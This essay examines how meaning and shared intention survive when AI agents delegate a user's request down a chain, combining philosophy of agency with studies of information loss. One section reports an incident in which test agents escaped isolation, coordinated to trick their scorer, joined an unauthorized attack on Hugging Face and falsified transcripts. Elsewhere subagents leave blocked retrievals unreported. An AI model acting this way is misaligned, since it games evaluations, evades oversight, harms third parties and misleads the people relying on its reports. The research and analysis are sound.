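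Unlike photocopiers, however, language models mostly produce new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald describe a simple program that swaps one name for another, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The result is false but meaningful, and it may be a sentence nobody has thought of before. Its words come from earlier texts and its structure from the input sentence. They suggest that language models do something similar on a larger scale. Because models reliably produce intelligible text when trained on intelligible text, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish, their new sentences can have derivative meaning. A sentence produced by picking words at random would not have derivative meaning, even if it happened to be a good sentence.

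Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If that community's writing had the same statistical patterns as English, a model trained on it would produce the same outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility. But a photocopier would also make the same marks whatever the marks meant, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies preserve meaning. Rewording may preserve meaning in their example too. If the imagined community writes exactly as English speakers do, its members presumably treat "step-free" and "without steps" as interchangeable, so a model that swaps one for the other would preserve whatever the phrases mean to them.

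### "Somewhere nice"

Suppose Ana's request also included the words "somewhere nice". An agent in the chain could copy them, reword them or decide what she meant by them. These tasks require very different things of the agent, though the sceptical argument treats them all as relaying.

If an orchestrator pastes Ana's sentence into the brief exactly, the copy has her meaning for the same reason that a photocopied letter has its writer's meaning. How accurately models copy is a matter for experiment. The sceptical argument is weakest here, because even people who think that models' own sentences are meaningless accept that a copy can carry its author's meaning. However, copying the words doesn't always preserve the content. "Don't tell my mother" is about Ana's mother only if the reader can tell that Ana wrote it, and "next Saturday" changes its meaning after the weekend. A letter has a date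 and a signature to prevent these misreadings, and a copied request needs something equivalent.

Rewording an instruction is harder than repeating it word for word. Ana's limit of €3,000 for 20 people can become "at most €150 a head", and a pocket calculator can do that division without understanding it. Translating "step-free access" into Portuguese for the restaurant is harder, but a process that reliably produces a phrase with the same meaning may still be enough. The sceptic can fairly say that people usually achieve such reliability by understanding both phrases, but this doesn't show that understanding is the only way to achieve it. We can check whether a translation has kept the meaning by comparing the two texts.

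A reworded instruction may match the original only under conditions that can change. If two guests drop out, Ana can afford a €160 menu for the remaining 18 (€2,880 in total), but an agent that has only the limit per head will turn it down.

"Somewhere nice" can't be reworded in this way, because no more specific phrase means the same thing. In a similar case from Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a babysitter says that Malik, who is five years old and 130 centimetres tall, is quite tall. This is true if she is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general, and her intention settles which she means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that nothing would settle it if a model without intentions produced the same sentence. They make an exception for a model that is "piggy-backing on an antecedent user prompt", as a model does when it passes on a request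 from Ana.

The exception helps if Ana had a standard in mind. Perhaps she meant somewhere quiet, because her mother is hard of hearing. Then there is a right answer, and the assistant may be able to find it in something she said earlier in the conversation. The assistant can be right or wrong about what she meant, whether it understands her or only predicts what people like her want. The venue agent has less information if its brief contains only the words "somewhere nice". It can fall back on what people usually mean by that, which may be a formal restaurant with loud piano music.

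But Ana may not have had any standard in mind, in which case somebody else has to decide what counts as nice. If she had asked a friend, the friend would choose quiet restaurants and could later explain that this was how she took the request. When an agent picks restaurants with white tablecloths, the sceptic can say that Ana didn't mean that and the agent didn't mean anything, so the booking depends on a standard that isn't anybody's interpretation of her words. This is the strongest case for the sceptical argument, because there is no earlier meaning for the agent to preserve.

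Even so, it may not succeed. Lederman and Mahowald mention a very precise thermometer that shows a temperature nobody has ever thought of. The reading still seems to refer to that temperature, because the maker intended every reading to refer to a temperature. Ana could similarly intend any reasonable choice by her assistant to count as "somewhere nice". Lederman and Mahowald doubt that a user's intentions can explain the meaning of models' words in general, since a model would give an equally meaningful answer to a randomly generated prompt. But Ana's prompt wasn't random, and her intention only needs to cover her own dinner. It would cover the white tablecloths, though probably not a nightclub.

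### Whose meaning is in the brief?

Suppose the assistant now sends this to the venue agent:

> Event 7: book an upscale restaurant in central Lisbon for 20. Max €150 per head. No steps.

Ana asked for 20 places, and the limit per head rewords the one she gave. She didn't say "upscale" or "central". She has never heard of "Event 7", a label the assistant made up for the dinner.

The label raises what Lederman and Mahowald call the problem of novel reference. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and describe him truthfully under an invented name. It described a "Marion Starlight", who joined the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description seems to fit Robespierre, and presumably nobody had called him by that name before, so the name can't have got this reference from the training data. The simplest explanation, they argue, is that the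 model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well enough. Anyone who gives that view some credence should take such cases as some evidence that models have intentions. If models do have intentions, the assistant may mean the dinner by "Event 7" in its own right. Searle would reject interpretationism, since the man in the room behaves as if he understood Chinese but doesn't understand it.

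Otherwise the label has to get its meaning from people. The developers may have intended their model's words to have their ordinary meanings, but that doesn't connect a new label to this particular dinner. Ana's intention is a better candidate, because she started the process and presumably wants whatever labels it needs to stand for the things she asked about. The meaning could also come from the reader. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising option for someone who denies that models have intentions. They attribute to Cappelen and Dever a version on which words can have meaning because of how readers would understand them, but they worry that it doesn't distinguish a written sentence from the same marks blown into sand by the wind.

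Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a model's words have only "ersatz" meaning, which a reader gives them by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. In the middle of a chain, there is nobody to do the pretending. The venue agent is another language model, so if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about models, it can't give the brief even an ersatz meaning. The brief might get one when Ana opens the log the next morning, after the agent has booked the restaurant. On their view, the agents would have produced a sensible booking from a series of meaningless texts. That isn't contradictory, but the usefulness of the texts would be easier to explain if they preserved some of what Ana meant.

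It seems best to trace the meaning of each part of the brief separately. "20" has Ana's meaning in the way that a copy does, and "€150 per head" has it as long as the number of guests stays the same. "Upscale" gets its ordinary meaning from English speakers, but the assistant, not Ana or those speakers, chose to apply it to this dinner, whether or not it meant anything by the word.

The assistant could have kept Ana's phrase by reporting it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman called Sita who overhears that "a bat is stuck in the window" and doesn't know which kind of bat the speaker meant. If she reports that someone said a bat is stuck in the window, her word "bat" means whatever the speaker meant by it. The assistant could similarly tell the venue agent that Ana asked for "somewhere nice" and that "upscale" is its own guess. The venue agent could then consider a quiet family restaurant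 with good food. Given only "upscale," the venue agent has no reason to suspect that the word wasn't Ana's, and it will probably pass over the place she would have chosen.

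## Must every agent in the chain share the user's aim?

A brief can preserve the meaning of Ana's words even if the agent that receives it has no interest in her dinner. Philosophers disagree about how much of an aim people must share to count as doing something together. On the stricter accounts, Ana and the messaging agent aren't doing anything together.

### What two cooks share

Bratman extended his theory of individual intention to people who act together. Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, explains the result with a couple who cook dinner on the same evening as their neighbour. All three intend to cook, but only the couple intend to cook together. On Bratman's account, this takes four things, and a fifth if they are to carry the intention out together:

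1. Each intends that they cook dinner. Intending to make one's own dish isn't enough.
2. Each intends this to come about partly through the other's intention.
3. Each intends it to come about through subplans that mesh, so that the detailed plans of both could succeed together.
4. All of this is common knowledge between them.
5. As they plan and cook, each responds to what the other intends and does.

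The conditions exclude some odd cases. A man who chops the vegetables by grabbing his wife's hands and moving them doesn't meet the second condition. If he secretly replaces the water she is about to pour into the pan with wine, he doesn't meet the third. Singers who get through a duet by watching the clock instead of listening to each other don't meet the fifth. Bratman calls this prepackaged cooperation.

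Bratman doesn't require people who act together to have the same reasons. One person may want to paint a house because the paint is chipping, and another because she is sick of the colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* adds that he doesn't require their motives or higher-level intentions to mesh. So the messaging agent would have to intend that it and Ana arrange the dinner, but it wouldn't have to care that Ana's mother is turning eighty.

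The agent has no such intention, because its brief covers only a table, a deposit and a message. Ana can't intend to arrange anything with an agent she has never heard of. Introducing them wouldn't be enough to meet the first condition. The agent would need a fuller brief, because it could know all about Ana and still intend only to confirm her table.

The second condition fails for the same reason, and it would probably still fail after an introduction. Ana wants a booking, but she doesn't particularly want to get it through somebody else's intention. An automatic form on the restaurant's website would suit her just as well.

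The third requires a commitment to making plans mesh, so a couple who disagree about water and wine can meet it if both intend to settle the disagreement. Ana and the agent have conflicting plans about telling her mother, but neither knows about the other, so neither can set out to resolve the conflict. Knowledge would help a great deal here, because an agent that knew of Ana's prohibition would presumably take her mother off the list.

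Common knowledge fails because Ana and the agent can't have common knowledge of intentions that one of them lacks, even if they learn of each other's existence. Responsiveness fails while Ana is at work and can't see what the agent is doing. If she could, she might move the dinner to eight because the restaurant is full at seven, but she would mostly correct the agent and expect it to adapt to her.

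Bratman's later version adds that each person's intention must depend on the other's. He needs this to answer the philosopher David Velleman, who objected that an intention settles what one will do, and that nobody can settle what "we" will do while it is partly up to someone else. Bratman replies that I can settle it if I can confidently predict that my intention will lead you to form yours, and you can do the same. Shapiro thinks this reply fails in a large organisation, where most people don't know of one another. It also fails in Ana's chain. Even if the agent learned to drop its task whenever Ana cancelled, the dependence would run only one way, because if the agent crashed, Ana would still want her dinner and would use another agent.

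None of this proves that Ana and the agent share no intention. Shapiro states the conditions as necessary, but a review of Bratman's later work, *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, describes the later version as offering only sufficient ones. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, also limits his account to small groups in which nobody has authority over the others. It covers a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor, which Ana's chain more closely resembles. The account also assumes that participants form intentions as planners do. Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, observes that small children and some animals interact in sophisticated ways without being planners in this sense, and he develops an account for them. Someone who doubts that language models have plans could look for a similar account of what agents do together.

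### Doing one's part

Kutz (2000), in *Complicity*, describes a bank robbery in which the driver knows he is taking part in a robbery but not that the target is a bank. Kutz asks whether the "they" in "They conspired to rob the bank" includes the driver. According to Shapiro, Kutz requires only that each participant have a "participatory intention", an intention to contribute to the joint activity.

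The messaging agent could plausibly have one. A language model can infer from "the table for 20" and "the family" that there is going to be a family dinner, and it can treat its own task as helping with that. Like the driver, it would know what it was contributing to only under a vague description. The payment tool gets only the details of a payment, so it has nothing to contribute to. A designer could make the messaging agent's case clearer by adding a sentence to the brief about whose dinner this is. (This assumes that a model can have intentions at all.)

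A participatory intention would make some difference to what the agent does. If the restaurant replied that it was closing down, an agent that meant to help with a dinner would have a reason not to pay the deposit, but an agent that meant only to pay it would not. But an intention to do one's part doesn't extend to parts that nobody has taken on. In another of Shapiro's kitchen examples, the husband intends to do his part by making the side dish and his wife intends to do hers by baking a cake, but neither is under any rational pressure to cook the main course.

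### Painters who don't care about the house

Shapiro thinks even Kutz requires too much. In his example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he says. He tells Baker to scrape the old paint off Abel's house and Charlie to put on a new coat. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker says it makes no difference to him, since he will get his money anyway. This shows that Baker never intended that they paint the house, or even to contribute to painting it. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, it seems right to say that they intentionally painted the house together.

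The participants share a plan. On Shapiro's account, somebody must have designed it at least partly for them, so that they can do the job together by following it. They accept the plan, which means they do their own parts and let the others do theirs. They settle conflicts peacefully and openly, they all know that these conditions hold, and the job gets done because they follow the plan. In a large group, it is enough if most members accept the plan.

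People who have never met can participate in the same activity in this way, although Shapiro wouldn't say they "work together". The masons who laid the foundations of a New York cathedral in the nineteenth century took part in the same project as those still laying bricks there. The messaging agent could likewise take part in arranging the dinner without working with Ana.

Shapiro uses authority to explain much of what Bratman explains by bargaining. This authority is a power to give orders within the activity, which is different from the right to act for Ana. In the simplest case, one person intends another to adopt her directives as subplans and adjust his other plans to fit. He intends to do so, and both know about these intentions. In larger organisations, people obey whoever holds a certain office, so they needn't know anything about the holder's intentions. An agent that takes orders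 from whichever program wrote its brief is in a similar position.

Orders also spare participants from having to negotiate. During the translation of Bun, agents kept discarding each other's unsaved work until Sumner had their instructions changed, which didn't require the agents to reach an agreement first.

The messaging agent meets many of these requirements. It does what its brief tells it to do, and Shapiro allows a plan to take shape as participants work out their own parts. The requirement to let others do their parts is harder to meet. Suppose Ana's brother plans to bring their mother to the restaurant on a pretext. The agent ruins his part by writing to her, and it couldn't have known this from its brief. Shapiro doesn't expect participants to know the whole plan, but they must be able to find out the parts that concern them and the participants they are likely to deal with. Subagents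 that get only a brief don't meet this condition unless a designer lets them look up the original request or ask someone who has it.

### When somebody drops out

When Charlie quits in Shapiro's painting example, Baker doesn't pick up a brush, tell Abel or try to persuade Charlie to stay. Shapiro uses this to show that Baker isn't committed to the painting, but it is also a reason not to rely on people like Baker.

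Suppose the venue agent asks another subagent to order the birthday cake, and that subagent stops with an error before doing so. The restaurant confirms the table and notes "no cake". The messaging agent reads this, but its job was to confirm the table, so it reports success. Ana doesn't learn that the cake is missing until the end of the meal.

Shapiro doesn't answer this objection directly, but he says what to do about indifferent participants. They will probably need detailed guidance, and the organisation may need people with authority to resolve conflicts and monitor the work. The aim is a practice "so thick with plans and mesh-creating mechanisms" that indifferent participants behave as committed ones would. Another of his cases suggests making payment depend on the whole result. If Abel pays only when the whole house is painted, Baker has a reason to get the job finished, even if he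 hates Abel.

Both remedies have counterparts in software. A standing rule could make every agent report anything missing from a confirmation, or the assistant could check the final booking against Ana's request before telling her it's done. A designer could also give the messaging agent the task of making sure the dinner is ready, with the confirmation as one step. That resembles paying for the whole house, because the agent's task isn't finished while the cake is missing.

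This reply is reasonable for breakdowns that a designer can foresee, such as a subagent stopping halfway. Yet Ding and colleagues found that subagents' failures often carried through to the final result, so current systems don't reliably catch even foreseeable breakdowns. The reply is weaker when no rule covers the problem. Then some agent has to know what the plan is for, a solution armies have long experience with, or know whom to ask. On Shapiro's account, someone must still be committed to the whole job, but the designer can limit that commitment to a few agents or people, who have to be watching when something goes wrong.

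### Acting in Ana's name

When a company's spokesperson reads out a statement, the company has announced something, whatever she thinks of the news. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains how one party's act can count as another's. The company authorizes her to speak for it, she accepts the role and acts in it intentionally, and the audience recognizes that she is speaking in that role. An individual can have a proxy too. If a homeowner gives someone power of attorney to sell a house, the owner sells it when the proxy signs the papers.

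Proxies can also appoint further proxies, provided that the principal and the people the proxies deal with recognise the arrangement. The messaging agent's confirmation could therefore count as Ana booking a table even if the agent didn't know what the table was for. The agent would need authorization that goes back to Ana, it would have to accept its role, and the restaurant would have to recognise the arrangement.

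Current systems meet these conditions unevenly. An agent acts in the role its standing instructions give it, but a sceptic about machine intentions will deny that it accepts the role. Even then, Ana might have booked the table herself, as people do by filling in a form. The restaurant can recognise a proxy if the message says that an agent is writing on Ana's behalf, but if the message is signed only "Ana", the restaurant will think it is dealing with her. Authorization depends on what Ana agreed to. If she let only her assistant act for her, the messaging agent isn't her proxy, however well it does the job. Ludwig gives the example of a court-appointed guardian who manages a child's property. The guardian acts in the child's name, but we don't say that the child is buying and selling.

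Ludwig's account also distinguishes the €600 deposit from the message to Ana's mother, although the two acts look alike in the messaging agent's log. Someone who lets an attorney invest his money counts as buying the shares she picks, although he doesn't intentionally buy those particular shares. In the same way, Ana can count as having paid the deposit, although she never thought about it. But a proxy's act counts as the principal's only within the limits of what the principal authorized, and Ana had ruled out any contact with her mother. So on this account, Ana paid the deposit but didn't tell her mother about the dinner. Whether she is responsible for the message is a separate question. *Proxy Responsibility* (2026) finds that philosophers have given little attention to when principals and proxies are responsible for such acts.

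### An aim that no user gave

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. Each had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

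Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they began looking together for a way to trick the automated scorer into passing them. The attack grew out of this work and seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scorer operated. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their tasks, but they thought it would help the group's research and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. At least one refused because it judged the activity malicious, according to a passage of the report quoted by a commenter on the forum LessWrong.

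These agents came much closer to Bratman's conditions than Ana and the messaging agent do. They knew about one another and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They adopted signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other, though conflicts still occurred. Some went further than Baker would for Abel and risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

The agents also subdelegated. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that started with this coordinator. The coordinator had something like authority in Shapiro's sense. Shapiro warns that such authority gives nobody a good reason to obey, since bank robbers can organise themselves in the same way.

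Some of the details may be wrong, because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse over a thousand very long transcripts. The agents under investigation had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts. But hundreds of these agents turned to the same target within a short time, which is also evidence of a common aim, in addition to what they wrote about their reasons.

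The agents shared the aim of tricking the scorer, which no principal had given them. It had some connection with what OpenAI wanted, because it was a way of appearing to complete the tasks the company had assigned. But on Ludwig's account, OpenAI didn't attack Hugging Face through these agents, because it hadn't authorized them to do so. This leaves open whether OpenAI must answer for the damage.

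So an agent's willingness to cooperate with other agents doesn't guarantee that it is serving Ana. To the agent receiving it, an assignment from the July coordinator looked much like an ordinary brief, a task that one agent writes for another. The agents that joined the attack could at least tell that it was outside their tasks, but the messaging agent can't tell whether the message to Ana's mother is outside its own.

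## How much of an instruction survives each handover

Ana's assistant left her prohibition out of its first brief, and the messaging agent then wrote to her mother. Whether that was bad luck depends on how much of an instruction is usually lost in a handover and how those losses build up along a chain.

In the simplest model, every handover keeps the same share *r* of the facts it receives, so *r*ⁿ of them remain after *n* handovers. If *r* is 0.98, the share left after six handovers is 0.98⁶, or about 0.89, so an instruction that starts with twelve facts arrives with ten or eleven.

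That average doesn't show how often at least one fact is lost. If each fact has an independent 98% chance of surviving each handover, the chance that all twelve survive all six is 0.98⁷², or about 23%. Ana needs all her conditions to survive, so the 23% matters more to her than the average.

The model assumes that all handovers are equally lossy, all facts are equally easy to lose, and a lost fact never comes back. It also leaves out anything an agent adds. Only the assumption that lost facts never come back is supported by a theorem.

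### Why a later agent can't restore what is missing

If the venue agent writes the second brief, M₂, from the first brief, M₁, alone, M₂ can be longer and clearer than M₁ but can't contain more information about Ana's request, X. This follows from the data-processing inequality, I(X; M₂) ≤ I(X; M₁), where I(X; M) is the mutual information between the request and a message, which measures how much reading the message reduces uncertainty about the request. The venue agent might guess that a birthday dinner is a surprise, since many are, but it would make the same guess from the same brief for a customer whose mother had chosen the menu herself.

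Tran and Kiela use this inequality to argue against multi-agent systems, as Anchan and Sen (2026) describe in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. They argue that a single agent that makes perfect use of its context is more information-efficient than agents that pass each other summaries, given the same reasoning budget. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (March 2026 version) prove a related result about decisions in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*. Without new outside information, a network of agents can't on average decide better than one ideal decision-maker who sees everything the network started with.

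They also show how losses add up. Let Y be the right answer and Mₖ the message after the *k*-th handover. If we score predictions of Y logarithmically, the loss from the *k*-th handover is I(Y; Mₖ₋₁ | Mₖ), the information about Y that the earlier message has and the later one lacks. The total loss is the sum of these terms. Each term is zero or positive, and they need not be equal. So the theorem shows that a chain can't gain information about the request, but not how fast it loses any.

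The inequality doesn't apply to an agent that can consult Ana's calendar or ask her a question, because that agent gets information from outside the chain. It also concerns what a message contains, and a reader may not manage to use all of that. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave a model a complete table of 1,024 yes-or-no entries in a compressed code, and the model found the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. When allowed more reasoning, it found the right entry in all 25.

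### Copying twelve facts six times

In 2024 and early 2025, researchers had language models play versions of the children's game of telephone, for instance by passing a text through a chain of translations. The text became distorted along the way. As Zeng points out in *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), these studies kept the message format fixed, and most didn't score the result against a known list of facts about a task.

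Zeng started from such a list. Each brief was a template filled with twelve invented facts about a software migration, a technical incident or a logistics job. The facts included quantities, deadlines, dependencies, prohibitions and who was responsible for what. The first agent received the brief and restated it in full in a set format, and each later agent saw only the previous agent's message. After every handover, a strong model answered twelve questions from the message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

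Two of the five formats were prose, one free and one with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes exactly. The third was JSON, a standard way of structuring data, with six fixed headings. The fourth used lines of subject, predicate and object, and the fifth used lines that pair a label with a value.

When a strong model relayed the messages, at least 97.3% of the facts survived six handovers in every format. Prose with the precision instruction lost none, and its messages were about a quarter shorter than the JSON ones. Label-and-value lines scored lowest, falling to about 97.3% after the first handover and staying there. If every handover had kept the same share of the facts (a constant *r* of 0.973), they would have ended at 85%.

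Zeng then repeated the test with a much weaker relay, a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). Between 61% and 82% of the facts survived. The table compares the measured results for four of the formats with the simple model's predictions, using the *r* from the first handover. Some of the measured values are calculated from the drops that Zeng reports.

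| Format, weak model | After 1 handover | After 6 handovers | Predicted by *r*⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with precision instruction | 96.2% | 81.7% | 79% |
| Subject, predicate, object | 81.9% | 61.2% | 30% |
| JSON | 80.0% | 75.3% | 26% |
| Label and value | 76.5% | 62.3% | 20% |

The simple model fits precise prose well but the other three rows badly. In those rows, the first agent has to convert prose into a rigid format, which is hard for a small model, while the later agents copy a format they have been given. A better formula is *a* × *r*ⁿ⁻¹, where *a* is the share that survives the conversion and *r* is the share that survives each copy. For JSON, *a* is 0.80. Of the facts that were right after the first handover, 94% were still right after the sixth, so *r* is about 0.988. Zeng suggests that the fixed headings give each fact a stable place, but also allows that the model may have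 seen a lot of JSON in training. Free prose, which isn't in the table, lost 21.8 points between the first and sixth handovers, more than any other format.

Real agents may do other work while they pass on a brief. When Zeng had the strong model explain which part of the brief was most urgent before writing it out, the messages grew by 24% to 53%, but the share of facts that survived changed by less than two percentage points. Zeng didn't repeat this with the weak model, where the extra work could have had a larger effect.

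A faithful relay also passes on mistakes. After the third handover, Zeng replaced the name of one responsible person with a plausible wrong one and let the weak model continue. The wrong name survived three more handovers in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. The error didn't noticeably damage the facts around it. If "20 people" becomes "12 people" in one of Ana's briefs, we should expect the restaurant to hear "12".

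The relay had no way to spot the mistake, because nothing else in the message implied the right name. Error-correcting codes repair damage by sending some information twice in different forms, and a brief could do the same. If it said "20 people, at most €150 a head, €3,000 in total", an agent that read "12" instead of "20" could notice that the sum no longer works. Zeng's test doesn't show whether models would notice.

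### Leaving out what the next stage needs

Zeng contrasts these results with a much worse one from Ao and colleagues, in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages. That figure appears in the March 2026 version of their paper. The October 2026 revision studies a different problem, in which a coordinator can go back to the source records, and its experiments are about allocating resources.

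The March experiment used 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each. A single agent running on GPT-4.1 mini got 90.7% right. A chain of two agents got 41.2%, three got 43.5%, and five got 22.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Most of the drop came with the first handover, and adding a third agent did not reduce accuracy further.

The agents' instructions explain much of this. In the chain of three, the first agent had to write two or three paragraphs on what the question was asking and which fields of knowledge it involved, without answering it. The second agent reasoned about the options from this analysis alone, and the third picked a letter. The first agent was not told to pass on the question or the options. If it left out what option B was, the others had no way to find out. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of unsuitable instructions than about the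 effect of adding handovers.

Ao and colleagues also tried a chain in which the first agent passed on its estimated probabilities for the four options. On 50 questions, this chain got 75.2% right after three stages, compared with 58.1% for prose. But an agent that sends probabilities has mostly answered the question, and the rest of the chain only has to pick the option with the highest number.

Probabilities work less well when no single agent has all the evidence. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which was delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that they match, and combining the two reports doesn't show whether they do. In their test of 60 such cases, which also involved capacity and temperature, combining the probabilities gave the right answer in 44 cases, while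 passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of withholding the original task from later agents. They split maths problems into a fixed series of stages, each with its own instruction. In one condition, only the first stage received the problem, and each later stage received only the message before it. In the other, every later stage also received the original problem, placed above that message. This is re-grounding, which means showing a later agent the original request alongside its brief. The model and the stage instructions were the same in both conditions, so the difference in accuracy is due to the missing problem.

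The largest loss of accuracy in the main tests was for Gemma 3 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, on 200 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. It solved 79.5% in a single call, 15.0% with four stages and no re-grounding, and 55.5% with four stages and re-grounding. Re-grounding therefore recovered 40.5 of the 64.5 points lost. The remaining 24-point loss suggests that splitting up a problem can lower accuracy even when every stage can see the problem.

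On another benchmark, Bu and colleagues showed three models a version of the problem with almost all its words blanked out, which kept the layout and most of the length. Accuracy didn't improve, so the longer input wasn't what helped. Showing half of the real problem recovered almost none of the lost accuracy either, presumably because half of a maths problem is rarely enough to solve it.

Much of the loss came from what the instructions told a stage to keep. In the four-stage chain, the first stage had to list the numbers given and say what the problem asked for. Take a problem in which Maria has 12 more tickets than Tom and they have 40 between them. The list would be "12, 40, how many does Maria have?", and nobody could get 26 from that with any confidence. Bu and colleagues varied this instruction in a chain of three stages. These are the points of accuracy that Gemma 3 12B lost without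 re-grounding:

| The stage has to keep | Written as prose | Written as a list |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers and the relationships between them | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Only the numbers | 11.5 | 36.5 |

For a stage that writes a list, adding the words "every relationship stated between them" cut the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0. The same addition reduced the loss for all nine models tested on MATH-500. For ten of eleven models, the loss was greater when the receiving stage could only write an expression to compute than when it could reason first.

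Copying a brief preserves facts better than condensing it because an agent can copy a brief without knowing what each fact is for. To condense it, the agent has to decide which facts a later stage will need. If its instructions point it to the wrong ones, it drops the same kind of fact every time. Changing the wording is much less of a problem, at least for a strong model. Zeng's strong model rewrote every brief as JSON and still had 99.8% of the facts after six handovers.

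These figures come from open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, which are much smaller and less capable than the best commercial ones, and from maths problems, where one missing relationship can make it impossible to reach the right answer. Better models may lose less, but even a good problem solver can't solve a problem it hasn't seen. Gemma 4 12B, one of the newest models in the study, solved 86.5% of the problems in a single call and still lost 37 points without re-grounding.

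### Where to show the request again

A designer could get the benefit of re-grounding at every handover by putting Ana's request in every brief. In tests by Bu and colleagues, this increased the total amount of text by about a sixth in the median case. It also shows Ana's private information to every agent in the chain, which gives the designer some reason to be selective about which briefs include the request.

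Re-grounding an earlier agent doesn't always help more, even though every later agent depends on it. Bu and colleagues tested a chain in which an early stage restated the problem fully and the next one condensed it. For all seven models on both benchmarks, re-grounding the stage that received the condensed message worked better than re-grounding the stage that wrote it. With Gemma 3 12B, re-grounding the receiving stage gained 23.5 points, close to the 25.0 gained by re-grounding every stage, while re-grounding the condensing stage lost 2.5 points. This makes sense because a stage instructed to condense will still do so when it has the full problem.

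In Ana's chain, the assistant had her full request and still left out the prohibition. Showing the request to the venue agent would help only if that agent then passed the prohibition on, which its instructions might give it little reason to do. The messaging agent was about to write to the family, and showing it the request would let it see the prohibition first.

It is harder to predict where a longer chain will lose the most. Bu and colleagues had a rule that predicted this from how one stage writes and what the next is allowed to do. They fixed its predictions before running two new chains, and they turned out to be wrong. They now recommend re-grounding one stage at a time and measuring the difference.

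### What an orchestrator adds and what a subagent doesn't report

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found that orchestrators also insert false facts, in addition to the omissions described above. The study tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two open models on requests such as finding the release years of five books. It compared a single agent that could search the web with an orchestrator that could not, and so had to send each item to a subagent that could.

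For facts from before the models' training data ended, the single agent and the delegated system both got 77% right on average. For newer facts, the single agent got 75% and the delegated system 66%. GPT-5 had the largest drop, from 89% to 35% on economic growth rates for 2025. But Qwen3-30B, one of the open models, did better with delegation in six of eight conditions.

One of the items was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron, and the subagent correctly answered 2015. The song was in GPT-5's training data and the novel couldn't have been, so GPT-5 substituted the song. When GPT-5 specified in a brief what kind of work a new title was, it was right only about one time in twenty.

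The *r*ⁿ model doesn't account for this kind of error. The title and the question both got through intact, but the brief was about something else. A single agent can make the same bad guess in a search query, but it then sees results about a novel and can correct the guess, whereas the orchestrator sees only "2015".

Information also gets lost when subagents report back. In one case, an orchestrator told a subagent to look up a growth rate on the World Bank's website. The site blocked the subagent, which didn't mention this in its answer, so the orchestrator sent further requests that ran into the same block. On items where a website had refused access, single agents still got about 73% right, while the two delegated versions got 52% and 54%.

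That comparison isn't quite fair, because the delegated systems ran into refusals more often and the items affected may have been harder. Stojanovska and colleagues say only that not seeing errors "may contribute" to the lower scores. When they told subagents to report failed retrievals, results improved only a little, so unreported failures are probably not the whole problem. Orchestrators also sometimes discarded correct answers. One rejected its subagent's answer about a book published in 2016 because it remembered the year as 2022.

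Still, an unreported failure could matter to Ana. Suppose the venue agent can't open the restaurant's page on wheelchair access and relies on an old review instead. If it returns only the restaurant's name, the assistant will tell Ana that the place is step-free, even though no agent in the chain has confirmed it.

An earlier taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, published by Cemri and colleagues in 2025, covers problems with specification, coordination between agents and verification. According to Zeng, such taxonomies attribute over a third of failures to misalignment between agents rather than to the ability of the underlying model. The case of the song shows why specification, coordination and verification problems can be hard to separate. The orchestrator specified the wrong task, the subagent didn't question it, and nobody verified the result.

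### When a handover is worth the loss

Delegation can still be worthwhile, because an agent that does everything itself can make mistakes when its context window gets crowded. The theorems against delegation assume an ideal decision-maker who doesn't have this problem.

In Anchan and Sen's model, each step of a task has some chance of failing, which rises with the amount of text in the agent's context window. Handing the task to a new agent starts a nearly empty window, but the handover itself lowers the chance of success. In their example, agents check a long ledger, one transaction per step. A new agent fails on about 1% of steps, but if it works through the whole ledger alone, its failure rate per step rises to about 5% by the 22nd transaction and 19% by the hundredth. Each handover multiplies the chance of success by about 0.98.

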